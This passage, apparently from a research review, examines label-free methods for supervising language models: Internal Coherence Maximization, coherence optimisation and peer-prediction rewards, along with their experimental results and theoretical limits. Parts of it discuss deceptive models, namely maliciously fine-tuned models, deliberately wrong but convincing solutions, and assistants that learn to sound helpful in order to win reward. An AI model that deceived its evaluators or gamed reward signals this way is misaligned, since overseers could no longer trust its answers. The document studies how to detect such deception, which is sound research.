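For their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The full search would have been too slow, so they used a variant that starts from the model's own judgements. It splits the data into parts, relabels each part with a model fine-tuned on the others, and settles contradictions in favour of the most confident label.

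They trained a reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels, starting both from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, and scored both assistants with a reward model built on the larger Claude 4 Opus. The assistant trained without human labels matched the other on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

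If the Opus reward model learned from human preferences, as reward models usually do, its scores are another prediction of human approval. An assistant that had learned to sound helpful would score well on chat whether or not its advice was good. Human labels did better in mathematics and code, where a reply is most clearly right or wrong. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of human labels on such tasks.

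The reward models can be compared more directly by their accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies. With 5,000 pairs labeled by ICM, average accuracy was 69 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. This was slightly better than with the same number of human labels for Haiku, but worse for Sonnet. Most of the reward models were near chance on two difficult parts of the test, while Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66 percent.

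An earlier version of the paper, from Claude's developer Anthropic, reported results only for Haiku. In that version, the assistant trained without human labels won 60 percent of head-to-head comparisons. The advantage disappeared with the stronger model, the opposite of what one would expect if label-free methods overtake human supervision as models improve. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Wen and colleagues still expect label-free methods to do better once models surpass people at most of the tasks in question.

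### Random labels achieve much of the gain

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM were responsible for its results. They measured the gap between a model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples in the prompt. A few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of that gap. Bootstrapping combined with logical constraints closed 83 to 100 percent, without directly searching for mutual predictability.

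Random labels contain no information about the truth, so they can only help the model recognise the task and the expected answer format. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within a percentage point of that achieved by prompts with correct labels. The intended concept was evidently already the model's default interpretation of the task. ICM's success on such data is therefore only weak evidence that mutual predictability would pick out the truth when something else was more salient.

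The label-free methods also stopped improving sooner. When Shrivastava and colleagues enlarged the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about ten points. The label-free methods they tested mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55 percent accuracy. They did not test ICM at this size.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without correct labels to check against, nobody could have known when to stop the search. Other researchers told them of similar problems, although one of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original findings on a different model with separate code.

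### The argument from a good prior

The best defence of these methods is that they do not search for coherence in a vacuum. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that a pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, so most coherent falsehoods are improbable from the start. They define the coherence of a list of answers $\pi=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ as the logarithm of its joint probability,

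$$\chi(\pi)=\sum_n\log_2 P(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}),$$

where $P$ comes from the pretrained model. The number of bits needed to write the list down, using the model to compress it, is about $-\chi(\pi)$. A set of unrelated falsehoods takes many bits, while answers that follow from a few principles take few.

Their main theorem concerns learning from $N$ correct labels. It considers the list that maximises

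$$\text{accuracy on the labels}-\sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2P(\pi)+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem gives a lower bound on this list's accuracy. The bound is highest when $P$ is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers, and a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that distribution.

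Several assumptions limit what this implies for ICM. The theorem's objective includes accuracy on correct labels, which ICM's objective lacks. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that pretraining can substitute for those labels. The theorem also measures accuracy against the distribution that the pretrained model approximates. If that is the distribution of what people write, a high score means agreement with people, and the guarantee would favour the wrong answer on subjects where most writers are wrong.

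The bound is also loose. The theorem requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than the length of the answers in bits. Suppose the answers take 100 bits and $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is 1,000. Keeping the main error term to ten percentage points then requires 200,000 correct labels, and the choice of prior changes the guarantee by at most about one point. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues caution that the method with the best lower bound need not be the best method, and they have not compared coherence with other ways of restraining a model.

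### When a rival is easier to predict

A small example shows how a prior that favours the truth can be outweighed. Suppose a model expects labels to follow either the truth or the opinion of a professor quoted in each prompt, and initially considers truth 1,000 times as likely. The questions are hard, so the model gives each label a probability of 80 percent if the labels follow the truth, but 99 percent if they follow the professor, because then it only has to read his opinion. The professor is right half the time. The table gives each labelling's score in bits, and scores closer to zero are better.

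| Score | Labels that follow the truth | Labels that follow the professor |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, 20 questions | −6.4 | −10.3 |
| Coherence, 100 questions | −32.2 | −11.4 |
| Mutual predictability, 20 questions | −6.4 | −0.3 |
| Mutual predictability, 100 questions | −32.2 | −1.4 |

The professor's labels incur a one-time penalty of about ten bits for being unexpected. The true labels lose about a third of a bit more on every question, so the professor's labels score better after 33 questions. Mutual predictability favours the professor's labels even sooner. ICM predicts each label from all the others, which already show that the labels follow the professor, so the initial preference for truth hardly matters. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues compare the two scores and note that philosophers have worried about a similar circularity when beliefs justify each other.

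Wen and colleagues answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features satisfy logical consistency with mutual predictability. This excludes features that the model cannot predict, such as coin-toss results, but it can still favour a simpler feature over the truth. That is consistent with the stress test by Canavan and colleagues, in which bootstrapping, their substitute for ICM, followed political stance when the prompt asked for factual correctness.

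Qiu, Ismail and colleagues accept that coherence can converge on a falsehood if the prior is bad enough. To avoid this, they require the truth to be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the prior. The example meets this condition, since with 100 questions the truth scores −32 and an average draw about −72. But the search selects the highest score, which is the professor's −11. With 100 correct labels and $\delta$ at 0.05, the truth would win, because the theorem's objective is 0.41 for the truth and 0.12 for the professor, who gets half the labels wrong.

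In one of their experiments, a style that began in a quarter of the answers spread to the rest. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. Then they repeatedly replaced answers with new ones that the model generated after seeing the others. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually offered "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and they measured style, not correctness.

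The same kind of procedure raised a small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K problems from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. Accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9 percent about halfway through and then declined, and finding the peak required correct labels.

In another test, a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged mathematical solutions by GPT-5, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing. The deceptive solutions seemed more probable when judged one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher when judged by how much related solutions helped to predict each other. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues argue that being plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. The result supports a narrower claim, because lies invented separately for each problem have little reason to support each other, whereas wrong solutions that all came from the same misconception would.

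### Peer prediction between language models

Peer prediction turns the same idea into a reward. In 2024, *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* drew on it to compare how informative language models' reviews of research papers were. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, went further and trained a model with it. Several models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model, which can be much weaker, tries to predict one model's answer $A_t$ with and without seeing another's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ earns

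$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t),$$

which is positive if its answer helped. Qiu, Carroll and Allen used copies of Llama 3.1 8B to produce answers and built 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. Training on these pairs restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through malicious fine-tuning, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. When they used models as judges instead, the judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the difference was over a hundredfold.

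This is good evidence that agreement can expose a deceptive model that a weak judge would believe. The accompanying theorem covers the same situation, with each model holding one private answer. It proves that if all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs, reporting that answer honestly is an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff. "Honestly" here only means that a model reports what it privately believes, so models that all believe a misconception would honestly repeat it.

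The theorem also compares honest reporting only with strategies that alter the private answer. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes the property behind such results, which is that garbling a report lowers the expected payment when payments measure the information two reports share. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) says that a rater who always answers "yes" earns nothing under two such schemes, as with the chance-corrected score. But a report based on a different signal, such as an answer's length or the reply people would expect, is not a garbled version of the truth. The guarantee in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) also leaves out strategies that only rename the answers, such as swapping "yes" and "no".

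The logarithmic reward can favour a shared cue even more strongly than the chance-corrected score did in the two-judge example. Each judge earns an average of 0.10 bits per question if both report the truth with 80 percent accuracy, but 0.55 bits if both report an irrelevant cue that they read with 95 percent accuracy.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen give a reason to expect the truth to do better than this. A well-informed model's answer can help an expert predict a less informed model's answer, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But the expert must be able to work out the likely mistake from the correct answer, which is hard for a model with 135 million parameters. The prediction is easy when the answer it is given already states the popular mistake.

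They also prove that a large and varied pool of models can make up for differences in prior beliefs. Variety helps against a lie tailored to one model, but not against an error that most of the models learned from the same text.

Their headline results compare honest models with deceptive ones and do not test the effect of a shared signal other than truth. Such a test would give several models the same irrelevant cue or popular misconception, reward them for predicting each other, and check whether their answers moved towards it. The photosynthesis experiment and Canavan and colleagues' bootstrapping tests are closer to this design. In both, a signal other than truth prevailed, but neither used a peer-prediction reward.
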